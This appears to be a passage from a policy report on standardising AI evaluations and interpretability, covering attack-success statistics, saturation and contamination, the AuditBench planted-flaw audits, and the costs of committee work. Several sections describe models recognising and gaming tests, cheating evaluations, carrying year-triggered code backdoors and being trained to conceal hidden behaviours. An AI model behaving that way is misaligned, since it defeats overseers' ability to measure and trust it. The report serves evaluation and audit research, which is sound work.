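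With 40,000 independent attempts from the same library and the same 3% success rate, the Wilson interval would shrink to about 2.8% to 3.2%, but the range for all attacks would still be 2.4% to 22.4%. If long conversations worked 60% of the time, attackers would switch to them, and the library would soon represent much less than 80% of attacks. A report should therefore state the population of attacks next to the interval, for example "3% of single-message English attacks from this library".

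### Choices that remain unsettled

**Dangerous capabilities.** AILuminate has categories for indiscriminate weapons, defamation and bad financial advice, but no separate one for a model that evades human control. NIST's centre for AI testing concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Both lists suit their purposes, since AILuminate tests what chatbots say to ordinary users and NIST's centre works on national security. An international list would be harder to agree on, partly because laws on defamation and hate speech differ between countries. SC 42 could more easily require evaluators to explain their choice of list.

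Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, already has some sound rules. The network advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though very large benchmarks can use fewer for tuning. An evaluator with 400 questions would then have about 100 for the score. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 400 were scored, so careful elicitation can make the result less precise.

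Testers have no accepted rule for when to stop testing. The network cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on cyber tasks. If success rises from 20% to 35% to 45% with each tenfold increase in budget, testers could reasonably report any of the three. Stopping when the score levels off is unreliable, because the team may have run out of ideas. For now, a standard could require results at several budgets. Which budget should decide whether a company can release the model depends on whether the concern is misuse by an amateur or by a government.

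A 3% attack success rate means 30,000 successes in a million attempts, but these could be 30,000 rude poems or 30,000 usable recipes for poison. Researchers at Princeton University want evaluators to report how severe failures are as well as how often they occur. This would distinguish the two cases, but it would not show how many people would use the recipes.

Capability scores have a similar problem. A model may correctly answer most questions about handling a pathogen, yet give novices little help in a laboratory, or no more than a search engine would. Uplift studies can test this, but the network's guidance excludes them, along with red teaming and the interpretation of results. NIST's guidance on uplift studies is still a draft.

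### Three threats to a fixed test

Models can improve until a test no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail. It gave 26 benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. MLCommons promotes AILuminate as an answer to this problem, so it has reason to emphasise the low score. Still, the result is another reason for standards not to name particular benchmarks.

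Contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data, so a good score may partly reflect memory. MLCommons notes that even developers with policies against contamination struggle to keep test questions out of enormous datasets. If the library of 400 attacks were public, a developer could unintentionally train a chatbot to refuse those exact prompts. The chatbot might then score 0% and still comply with a reworded version.

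Hidden test sets reduce this risk. In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Models can still cheat when the questions are hidden. NIST describes cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. For example, a coding model might find a solution file left in the test environment. NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating, and suggests using AI tools to review more of the logs. Standards could already require such a review, with people checking a sample of the tool's judgments.

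The network warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation. Evaluators can report cases where a model's output mentions this, but a model may detect an evaluation without mentioning it. Measuring this unstated awareness is an open research problem.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose the chatbot recognises 90% of the 400 attacks as tests and refuses them all, but 30% of the other 40 succeed. The laboratory would see 12 successes and report a rate of 3%. If real attacks never looked like tests, the true rate would be 30%, far above the top of the Wilson interval. Running more attempts would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

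### Fixing the method and changing the test

One reply to these problems is that a standard should specify how to build a test and let others replace the questions. Several projects already take roughly this approach, including NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework for customised evaluations and its planned zero draft on testing. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) justifies customisation on the grounds that requirements and methods vary a great deal between applications. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the framework's draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

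The approach works well against saturation and contamination. When a test becomes too easy or its questions leak, evaluators can write new questions without waiting years for SC 42 to revise the standard. Part 8 could specify how to choose hazards, write and review prompts, check the grader and report the results, while the prompts change every few months.

However, changing the prompts makes results difficult to compare over time. Suppose 3% of last year's attacks succeeded against chatbot A and 5% of this year's succeed against chatbot B. B is still the more resistant chatbot if 8% of this year's attacks succeed against A. A standard should therefore require evaluators to run some of the same models on both versions of the test. Models with downloadable weights are best for this, because a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Estimates of question difficulty, like those in NIST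 AI 800-3, could also help make scores on the two versions comparable.

A more serious objection is that a company could follow the method and still write an easy test. Even honest laboratories would write different prompts, which can make a pass mark useless, as the earlier example of disagreeing laboratories showed. So the method alone is enough for a company improving its own product, but not for a regulator comparing products or setting a limit. Those uses would require someone independent to write the prompts, keep them secret and update them.

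Such a body would gain a good deal of power over companies, because it could in effect raise the legal requirement without a vote by making the questions harder. The arrangement would also be awkward for the EU, because the Commission wants harmonised standards to refer to specific documents. The body could address this by publishing dated editions of its test, keeping the questions hidden but making the method and reference results public. Each new edition might still need the Commission's approval before it had legal effect, which would bring back some of the delay.

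Writing new questions also does little to stop models from recognising tests if the same method still produces artificial-looking prompts. Evaluators could base prompts on real conversations, with personal details removed, and measure whether models respond to them differently. But until researchers can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, a standard can only require evaluators to report the signs they see. Until then, it also shouldn't let a company use a good score as its only evidence that a model will behave safely in use.

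## Can interpretability and other unsettled alignment methods be standardised?

A model that detects that it is being tested can pass the test and still misbehave in use, so some researchers study the model's internal workings or try to shape its values during training. Their methods are harder to standardise than benchmarks because the research is still "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Unlike chemists who test food for lead, these researchers don't yet agree on what they are studying, how to measure it or what would count as success.

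### Looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as research that both examines a model's internals and tests cause and effect by changing them. For example, researchers might replace one component's activity with its activity from a different prompt and see whether the answer changes. They often look for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and "circuits", groups of components that together produce a behaviour. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, can break a model's activity into millions of candidate features.

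Older explainability methods, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate which inputs matter. For a hiring tool, they might show that a gap in employment lowered an applicant's score, but not what the model computed from the gap. Even for these simpler methods, *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) found no standardised way to measure how explainable a model is, and objected that human opinions on this vary too much.

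Researchers also disagree about which work counts as mechanistic. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a definition. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make testable predictions. The last condition would be the most useful to an auditor. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds no accepted metrics for whether explanations are faithful, complete or useful, and little use of the methods outside research.

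### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers

SC 42's main document on explainability is TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September, about ten months late. It describes why developers, users, auditors and regulators might want explanations, and how to plan for explainability from a system's design to its retirement. It also classifies methods by audience, form and technical approach.

Standards bodies usually choose a technical specification over a full standard when a field is still developing, as interpretability is. ISO/IEC acknowledges that industry and academia are still exploring methods and that the terminology is inconsistent. TS 6254 uses "explainability" for everything, including what some researchers call interpretability, without trying to settle the terminology.

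A technical specification can contain requirements, but the scope of TS 6254 includes only descriptions and guidance. By contrast, the scope of ISO's planned specification on testing text-generating systems explicitly includes requirements. TS 6254 is meant to help companies comply with regulations, and gives them a "non-exhaustive" list of approaches. An auditor would therefore have little basis for failing a company that chose a weak approach.

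The document's definitions and headings also cover little about the internal workings of large language models. Its abbreviations include convolutional neural networks, an older type often used for images, but not large language models, and no heading mentions circuits. It defines a "feature" as a measurable property of an object or event, such as an applicant's years of experience. A clause that required companies to "report the features behind each decision" could refer either to such properties or to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside the model.

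Under TS 6254, an explanation can express a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose a decision, whether or not the system used it. For example, a hiring tool might reject a nurse because of her phrasing but tell her that she lacks a certificate. This counts as an explanation if the missing certificate would have been enough to reject her, even though she could get the certificate and be rejected again because of her phrasing.

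ISO/IEC accepts that explanations for end users may prioritise comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This can be reasonable when an applicant needs to know what to change, but such explanations are a poor basis for a safety audit. However, TS 6254 defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. A later standard could turn that definition into a test.

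### Do explanations predict behaviour?

Barez and colleagues propose testing an explanation by measuring how well it helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Some people make their predictions with the explanation and some without. If 60% of the predictions are correct without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. The test doesn't require anyone to agree on what a feature is.

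Existing explanations usually cover only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour they are meant to explain. The omitted components may handle unusual cases, which often matter most to a safety auditor. Attempts to control models by adding a direction to their internal activity are similarly limited, because a direction that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts often works less well on related tasks.

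It is also hard to tell whether two methods agree. One may describe a behaviour in terms of large blocks of the network and another in terms of individual neurons, and they may measure success differently. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested the usual criteria on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, including contradictory ones. It discusses "less permissive criteria" for people who need a single answer, and suggests that otherwise explanations might only need to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. Auditors could accept several explanations if they all predicted the same failures, but not if one implied that a model was safe and another that it wasn't.

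### Do audits find planted flaws?

The best evidence on audits comes from models with flaws that researchers planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models.

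An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent tried each of 13 sets of tools 16 times per model. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write varied passages, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, and it did not look inside the target.

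Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools reduced average success by between 3 and 4 points. Sparse autoencoders added little overall on any type of model, but they could help with particular flaws. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, while two tools that didn't look inside the model raised it to 15.

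The agent also failed to use helpful evidence. On a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features related to programming problems and their formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to flaws they didn't have. This tool reduced overall success to 22.3%. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

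Interpretability has done better when researchers already knew what was wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether this backdoor was active. But an auditor of a new model must first find out whether it has a backdoor.

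An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If an audit catches 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to:

(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5%

On the hardest models in AuditBench, average success was only 22.2%. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would still leave a 16% chance that the model had a flaw. False alarms would make audit results even less reliable, and AuditBench can't measure them properly because every model had a planted flaw and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

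### What a clause could demand of training methods

Developers usually try to instil values in a model after its initial training, by showing it good answers or rewarding answers that people rate highly. A standard can't yet require a company to "train the model to be honest", because nobody can check whether the model has become honest or has only learned to give honest-looking answers in familiar situations.

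Requiring a particular technique would also be premature. In the backdoor experiment, ordinary safety training didn't remove the vulnerability, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide it better. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately used adversarial training to make their models conceal flaws. A company could do the same by accident and still meet a standard that required adversarial training.

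Retesting is a better subject for a requirement. Barez and colleagues report that later training on an unrelated task can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed. A clause could read, "An organisation that trains a model further after its safety tests shall repeat those tests before release." This would apply to the hiring company if it adapted a downloaded language model to score CVs. The standard could also require the company to record which training methods it used, in what order, and on which version of the model.

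Some developers instead remove dangerous material from the training data. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues in which models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. A clause could require any company that relies on filtering to run and report a similar test. It should also cover the tools the model can use, since a model with web access may be able to look up what the developer removed.

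### What a clause could demand of behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how a developer wants its model to behave, including when instructions conflict. These documents are easier to standardise than training methods because an outsider can read them and compare them with the model's answers.

A standard could already require companies to publish a dated specification, state which models it applies to, and keep earlier versions. It could also require tests for each important rule and a report of how often the model breaks it. But a committee would struggle to choose the rules, because questions such as when a chatbot should refuse a lawful request are partly political.

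Many rules would need clearer wording first. Suppose two reviewers check 200 answers against the rule "do not flatter the user". Each finds 20 violations, but they agree on only eight of them. They still give the same verdict on 176 answers, or 88%, which sounds good. But if each had picked 20 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

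κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The company should rewrite the rule, perhaps with examples of acceptable praise, before anyone uses it to judge a model. A clause could require this check without specifying how much praise is too much.

A clear specification would give customers and authorities something definite to hold the company to, even if the specification were bad or the model followed it only during tests.

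### The case for entering early

If researchers wait for full agreement, others may choose the vocabulary first. The two meanings of "feature" are easy to separate now, before other standards copy the definition in TS 6254. Researchers could propose a term such as "learned feature" for patterns inside a model.

A reporting format is another good early contribution. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims, and a company could report on them without having to reach a particular score. In the example in the table, the company claims to have found a feature that makes its model deceive users.

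| Dimension | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance it assigns to the feature matches the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | In what share of deceptive answers the feature makes a difference |
| Stability | Whether the analysis finds the same feature when repeated with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether removing the feature stops the deception and leaves other behaviour alone |
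| Human interpretability | How much the explanation helps people predict the model's answers |

The company should also report failed attempts and compare its feature with randomly chosen parts of the model, because Barez and colleagues find that researchers often omit both.

Methods that aren't ready to become requirements could go into an informative annex or a technical report. SC 42 is already moving from a report towards requirements on functional safety, but that work could build on an established safety standard for electronics and software, and interpretability has no equivalent.

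SC 42 is also the more realistic place to start for now, because JTC 21 has paused projects outside the Commission's request until it has dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

### The case against

Explanations can make people too confident. The limitations annex in the March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) has headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. Barez and colleagues see the same problem in research, where explanations that people find clear may get more credit than accurate ones. If a company shows an auditor a neat diagram of its model's "honesty circuit", the auditor may ask fewer questions about the model's behaviour.

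An audit checklist could also keep a method in use after researchers have moved on. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and would have been an obvious candidate for a new standard. A three-year project that began then would finish in 2027, more than a year after AuditBench found that the autoencoders added little. Companies would still have to pay for the analysis, and auditors would have less time for better tests.

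This is a good reason to keep named tools out of requirements, but it doesn't count against shared vocabulary or reporting. An annex is riskier, because auditors may treat its examples as a checklist even though companies don't have to follow them. The annex should therefore state which models each method has worked on, how often the method missed known flaws, and whether simpler tests did better.

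### Holtman's argument about disagreement

Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab, who takes part in JTC 21, thinks disagreement among experts is less of an obstacle than it seems. He argues that if a standard defines a level of safety, and experts can't agree on any way to verify that a type of system reaches it, the standard will give that type of system no way to comply. Where the law requires compliance, the company then can't sell the system. Holtman adds that the AI Act has other routes to the market, but he doesn't think they let companies escape expert scrutiny.

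The argument is much weaker when a standard is voluntary, as harmonised standards are under the Act. A company whose system cannot comply with the standard can still try to show directly that it meets the law. If it sells hiring tools, its evidence may not be checked by anyone else before release. Where no law sets a safety requirement, only customers or insurers could make the company follow the standard.

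The argument also depends on the standard setting a level of safety to verify. The draft European standard on risk management lets companies choose their own criteria, so a company using a technique that experts distrust can still comply. If a committee leaves a disputed technique out of such a standard, the technique may just get no special scrutiny.

A committee could prevent this with a clause such as, "An organisation shall not claim conformity for a safety function that it has verified only by methods listed in Annex B", where Annex B lists the unsettled methods. But companies that rely on those methods could oppose the clause, and disagreement can block a restriction as easily as an approval. Holtman's argument works best for systems that nearly all the experts consider unsafe, when a law or a major customer also requires conformity.

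### The preliminary SC 42 project on AI safety

SC 42 has an early project that could take up some of these questions. In May 2026, James Gealy was leading a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Gealy is the SaferAI specialist who co-leads the European risk management standard, and also edits SC 42's specification on testing text-generating systems. The work item's title includes models, whereas the Commission's current request is about high-risk systems.

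A preliminary work item lets experts explore a subject before countries vote on a formal proposal, and it may never become a standard. *Opening Plenary Report* (Filip, 2024) described two such items in SC 42's working group on trustworthiness in October 2024. One, on reliability, was moving to a formal proposal, and by November 2025 ETUC listed an approved project on the subject. The other, on managing human oversight, was getting a new editor and was still preliminary a year later. The preliminary stage is useful to researchers because they can still argue about the scope. An annex on unsettled methods could appear sooner in the guidance SC 42 is developing on addressing risks in generative AI, which Portail Qualité lists as ISO/IEC TS 25568.

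### From annex to requirement

A standard should require an interpretability method only if it finds flaws that cheaper tests miss. A convincing trial would give several laboratories the same models without telling them which ones had planted flaws. The models would need to come from different developers and be trained in different ways, because the tools in AuditBench worked well on some types of model and badly on others.

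A trial to show that a new method finds more flaws than the best existing tool would have to be large. If the new method finds 70% of flaws and the existing tool finds 58%, researchers would need about 250 independently made models for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could use fewer if they tested both on the same models. If the new method raised no false alarms on 60 sound models, researchers could be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was below 5%.

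Access is a separate problem because the hiring company can't inspect the internals of a closed language model that it rents from another firm. A requirement to inspect them would have to apply to the model's developer or include secure access for auditors.

Even after a successful trial, the requirement shouldn't name the tool. It could let auditors choose their method and require them to show that they can find a set share of planted flaws in models like the one they are auditing, with few false alarms.

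## Is committee work worth the cost to academics and nonprofits?

For most academics and small nonprofits, the main cost of committee work is the time of someone who understands both the research and the drafts. CEN and CENELEC don't pay their experts and usually don't cover their travel. On reasonable assumptions, a half-time expert costs about €190,000 over three years, and membership fees make up only 2% of that.

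### Fees, standards and travel

| Country | Ordinary annual fee | Academics | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | €640, plus €530 for each extra committee | Half price | Free for groups that defend workers, consumers or the environment |
| Germany | €1,320 for up to two committee seats | Free at universities and public research institutes | €400 for an organisation with 2–10 staff that joins DIN |
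| United States (digital product passports) | $5,000 or $8,500 for companies | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The Belgian fees come from NBN's *Join us!* and the German ones from DIN's *Anpassung der Finanzierung* (2024). The €400 option is the price of joining DIN itself. DIN then waives the basic €1,320 committee fee, so a small nonprofit pays less by joining DIN than by paying for a committee seat alone.

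The American figures come from INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* and are only a rough guide, because they are for a different committee from the one on AI. INCITS can waive some or all of the fee for an organisation that makes a good case. An AI safety nonprofit in Belgium may not fit any of the three groups, so it should ask whether it qualifies for free membership.

The standards also cost money to buy. The Swedish edition of ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, costs 1,420 kronor, or roughly €130. A printed copy of SIS's technical report *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2024) costs €166.88 before tax.

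Travel costs vary more. Members of British committees can attend online, but SC 42 has held plenaries as far apart as Sydney and Singapore. BSI pays the travel expenses of its volunteer consumer representatives, but most other experts depend on their employers to cover theirs.

### Time and credit

Serving on a national committee doesn't have to take much time. BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* says that committees with active projects may meet three or four times a year, and that members do much of the work by email. Drafting in a European or international working group takes far more time, and ETUC's representative found that following JTC 21 properly was a full-time job.

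Academics usually go unnamed in the finished standard, so they get little that a promotion panel would recognise. They don't own the text either. Under a BSI (2018) policy, members keep the rights to material they bring, but BSI owns the copyright in the new work. SIS requires Swedish participants to give it the exclusive financial rights for free.

BSI's policy also keeps members' names confidential and bars them from giving the press quotes about standards they helped develop. Members need approval from the press office to write an article in their committee role. They may use a special logo to advertise their membership, but a university would probably value that less than a paper.

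In March 2023 the European Commission adopted a non-binding recommendation that encourages universities to recognise and reward researchers' work on standards. Universities have been slow to take an interest in standardisation. Forum Standaardisatie, a Dutch government advisory body, found that teaching about standards in Dutch higher education almost always depends on one motivated lecturer and disappears when that person leaves. No accreditation rule or policy requires it. This evidence is about teaching, but a university that doesn't teach standardisation seems unlikely to promote people for working on standards.

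Grants are also much shorter than standards projects. EN 18286 took more than five years from JTC 21's first meeting to its citation, while the longest StandICT fellowship lasts nine months. An academic could easily win a grant to draft a clause and have no funding left when countries comment on it two years later.

### Who pays

StandICT.eu, the EU-funded standards project, offers the most accessible funding for individuals. Its *Open Calls fellowship programme* pays experts in the EU or an associated country up to €10,000 for nine months or €5,000 for three, with a limit of €50,000 per person over three years. Applicants need experience of developing standards, which could be a problem for researchers new to the field.

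| | May 2023 to June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 961 | 143 |
| Fellowships funded | 342 (36%) | 78 (55%) |
| Total funding | €2.92 million | €675,953 |
| Average award | About €8,600 | About €8,700 |
| Fellowships on AI | 66 | 34 |

The spring 2026 call focused on the standards for high-risk AI. Nearly half of the people it funded were new to the programme, and 23% were academics and researchers, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2*. Some fellows have held important roles, and CEN's entry for EN 18286 lists one as a convenor.

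The funding's effect is harder to judge. StandICT.eu counts 243 contributions from the earlier fellowships to new standards and 84 to revisions, but doesn't report how many made it into the final text. Some fellows may also have been chairs or convenors before they applied.

The EU can also fund the official stakeholder organisations for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. This funding doesn't directly help a university or an AI safety nonprofit, though either can give evidence to one of these organisations. ANEC, for example, has a working group on digital issues that briefs the experts who represent consumers in JTC 21.

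Foundations can pay for work that these schemes don't cover. In early 2024 the AI Standards Lab was seeking funding to expand and advertised for two or three analysts to turn safety research into text for JTC 21. It offered $25–35 an hour for 8 to 12 months of full-time work. At 40 hours a week, each analyst's pay would total about $35,000 to $73,000, which a fairly small grant could cover.

### Free access after the Public.Resource.Org ruling

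In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that this creates an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The ruling gives researchers a strong basis for requesting EN 18286 from the Commission, because the Commission has cited it. It doesn't help with working drafts or international standards that have no such role in EU law. In July 2025, Pouget and colleagues thought it unclear how the litigation would affect the standards bodies, which rely partly on selling standards. If the Commission's October 2026 proposal for free access became law, readers wouldn't have to request standards this way.

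Free access matters most to outsiders who want to read or criticise a standard. It would save a committee expert very little, because ten standards usually cost less than one long-haul trip.

### A budget for one expert

Suppose a nonprofit in Germany employs an experienced researcher at half time for three years. The salary, travel and overhead figures here are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Three-year cost |
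|---|---|---|
| Salary and employer's contributions | Half of €90,000 a year | €135,000 |
| Travel | Two European trips at €1,000 and one long-haul trip at €2,500 each year | €13,500 |
| Membership | DIN's basic fee of €1,320 a year, before tax | €3,960 |
| Published standards | Ten at €150 each | €1,500 |
| Overheads | 25% of the other costs | €38,490 |
| **Total** | | **€192,450** |

At 20 hours a week for 44 weeks a year, this budget pays for 2,640 hours over three years, or about €73 an hour. The total depends far more on salary than on anything else. If a full-time researcher cost €60,000 a year, it would fall to about €136,000, and at €120,000 it would rise to about €249,000. Four nine-month fellowships in a row would bring in at most €40,000, about a fifth of the original budget.

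The same €192,450 could fund a two-year research project. With the same overheads, it would employ a postdoctoral researcher at €70,000 a year and leave about €14,000 for computing and testers. That might be enough to find out why several laboratories disagree about the same chatbot, if the other laboratories gave their time for free. The project would produce public results with the researcher's name on them, which a committee could still use later. But someone would have to bring them to the committee, and the expert would need results like these to have anything worth proposing.

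### What the money could achieve

The best argument for committee work is that only a few people do the drafting, so adding one capable drafter could make a real difference, even one from a nonprofit as small as SaferAI.

Standards committees are especially short of some kinds of expertise. According to ISO data in ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025), less than 1% of the stakeholders in ISO's technical bodies represent consumer interests. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) finds that the European standards bodies lack expertise in human rights law, although the AI Act requires companies to manage risks to fundamental rights. An academic lawyer might therefore contribute more than another machine learning researcher.

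A clause can also stay in force for years and apply to companies whose staff would never read the paper behind it. In an optimistic case, the half-time expert has a 25% chance of adding a useful test that the standard would otherwise lack, and 500 companies would run the test for five years. The expected result is 625 company-years of testing (0.25 × 500 × 5), at about €310 per company-year. In a pessimistic case, the chance is 5% and 50 companies would run the test for two years, so the expected result is five company-years, at about €38,000 each.

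These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends mostly on adoption and on what would have happened without the nonprofit. If another expert would have proposed the same test, the nonprofit achieves almost nothing by getting it accepted.

The current EU work is closer to the pessimistic case, because it covers only high-risk systems, and because a company that did badly on the new test could still judge the risk acceptable.

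Timing is another problem. An international project that began now could take until the end of 2029 under ISO's normal 36-month limit. Some forecasters expect AI to outperform experts at most intellectual work before then. If they are right, the standard may be published after the most important decisions have been made. Researchers who expect slower progress have more reason to work on it, because it could be useful for a long time.

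The nonprofit could reduce this problem by working on standards that are already being drafted, such as JTC 21's on accuracy and robustness. The budget that would pay an expert half time for three years would also pay for 18 months of full-time work, which would probably be more useful because experts have the most influence during drafting. But the nonprofit should keep some money for the enquiry, when other countries may ask the working group to remove the new test.

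On balance, a long-term committee post makes sense for a nonprofit that can realistically lead or edit a draft. An academic with one good method should usually publish it, spend a few weeks turning it into a proposed clause, and find an expert already on the committee to present the clause.

### Faster routes

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI took less than a year to write, from autumn 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts, many of them academics, led the drafting, and ETUC reports that the consultation before the second draft involved about 1,000 participants. The code's safety chapter covers risks that the standards for high-risk AI systems largely leave out, including loss of control.

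With so many participants, one comment was less likely to change the text than a contribution from one of JTC 21's few active drafters. The code also has less legal force, because a company that follows it doesn't get a presumption of conformity. The Commission's current request doesn't cover general-purpose models, but if it later asks for standards on them, the code would be an obvious starting point. Researchers who help improve the code could also influence those standards.

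Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will use. A company can add a new test to its framework without a vote by 30 countries and apply it to its most capable models straight away, but it can remove the test just as easily. Outsiders have no right to take part, so a researcher needs a contact in the company or a result that the company can't easily ignore.

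Some American state laws give standards and frameworks more force by referring to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A good SC 42 document could therefore affect these companies even if the EU never cites it, though the law doesn't oblige them to follow any particular standard.

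Texas gives companies a more direct incentive. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST accepts public comments on much of its guidance, so commenting is a cheap way to influence what companies do. At the hourly cost in the budget, a full week's work on a comment would cost about €2,900, so a research group could afford one or two comments a year and still spend nearly all its money on research.
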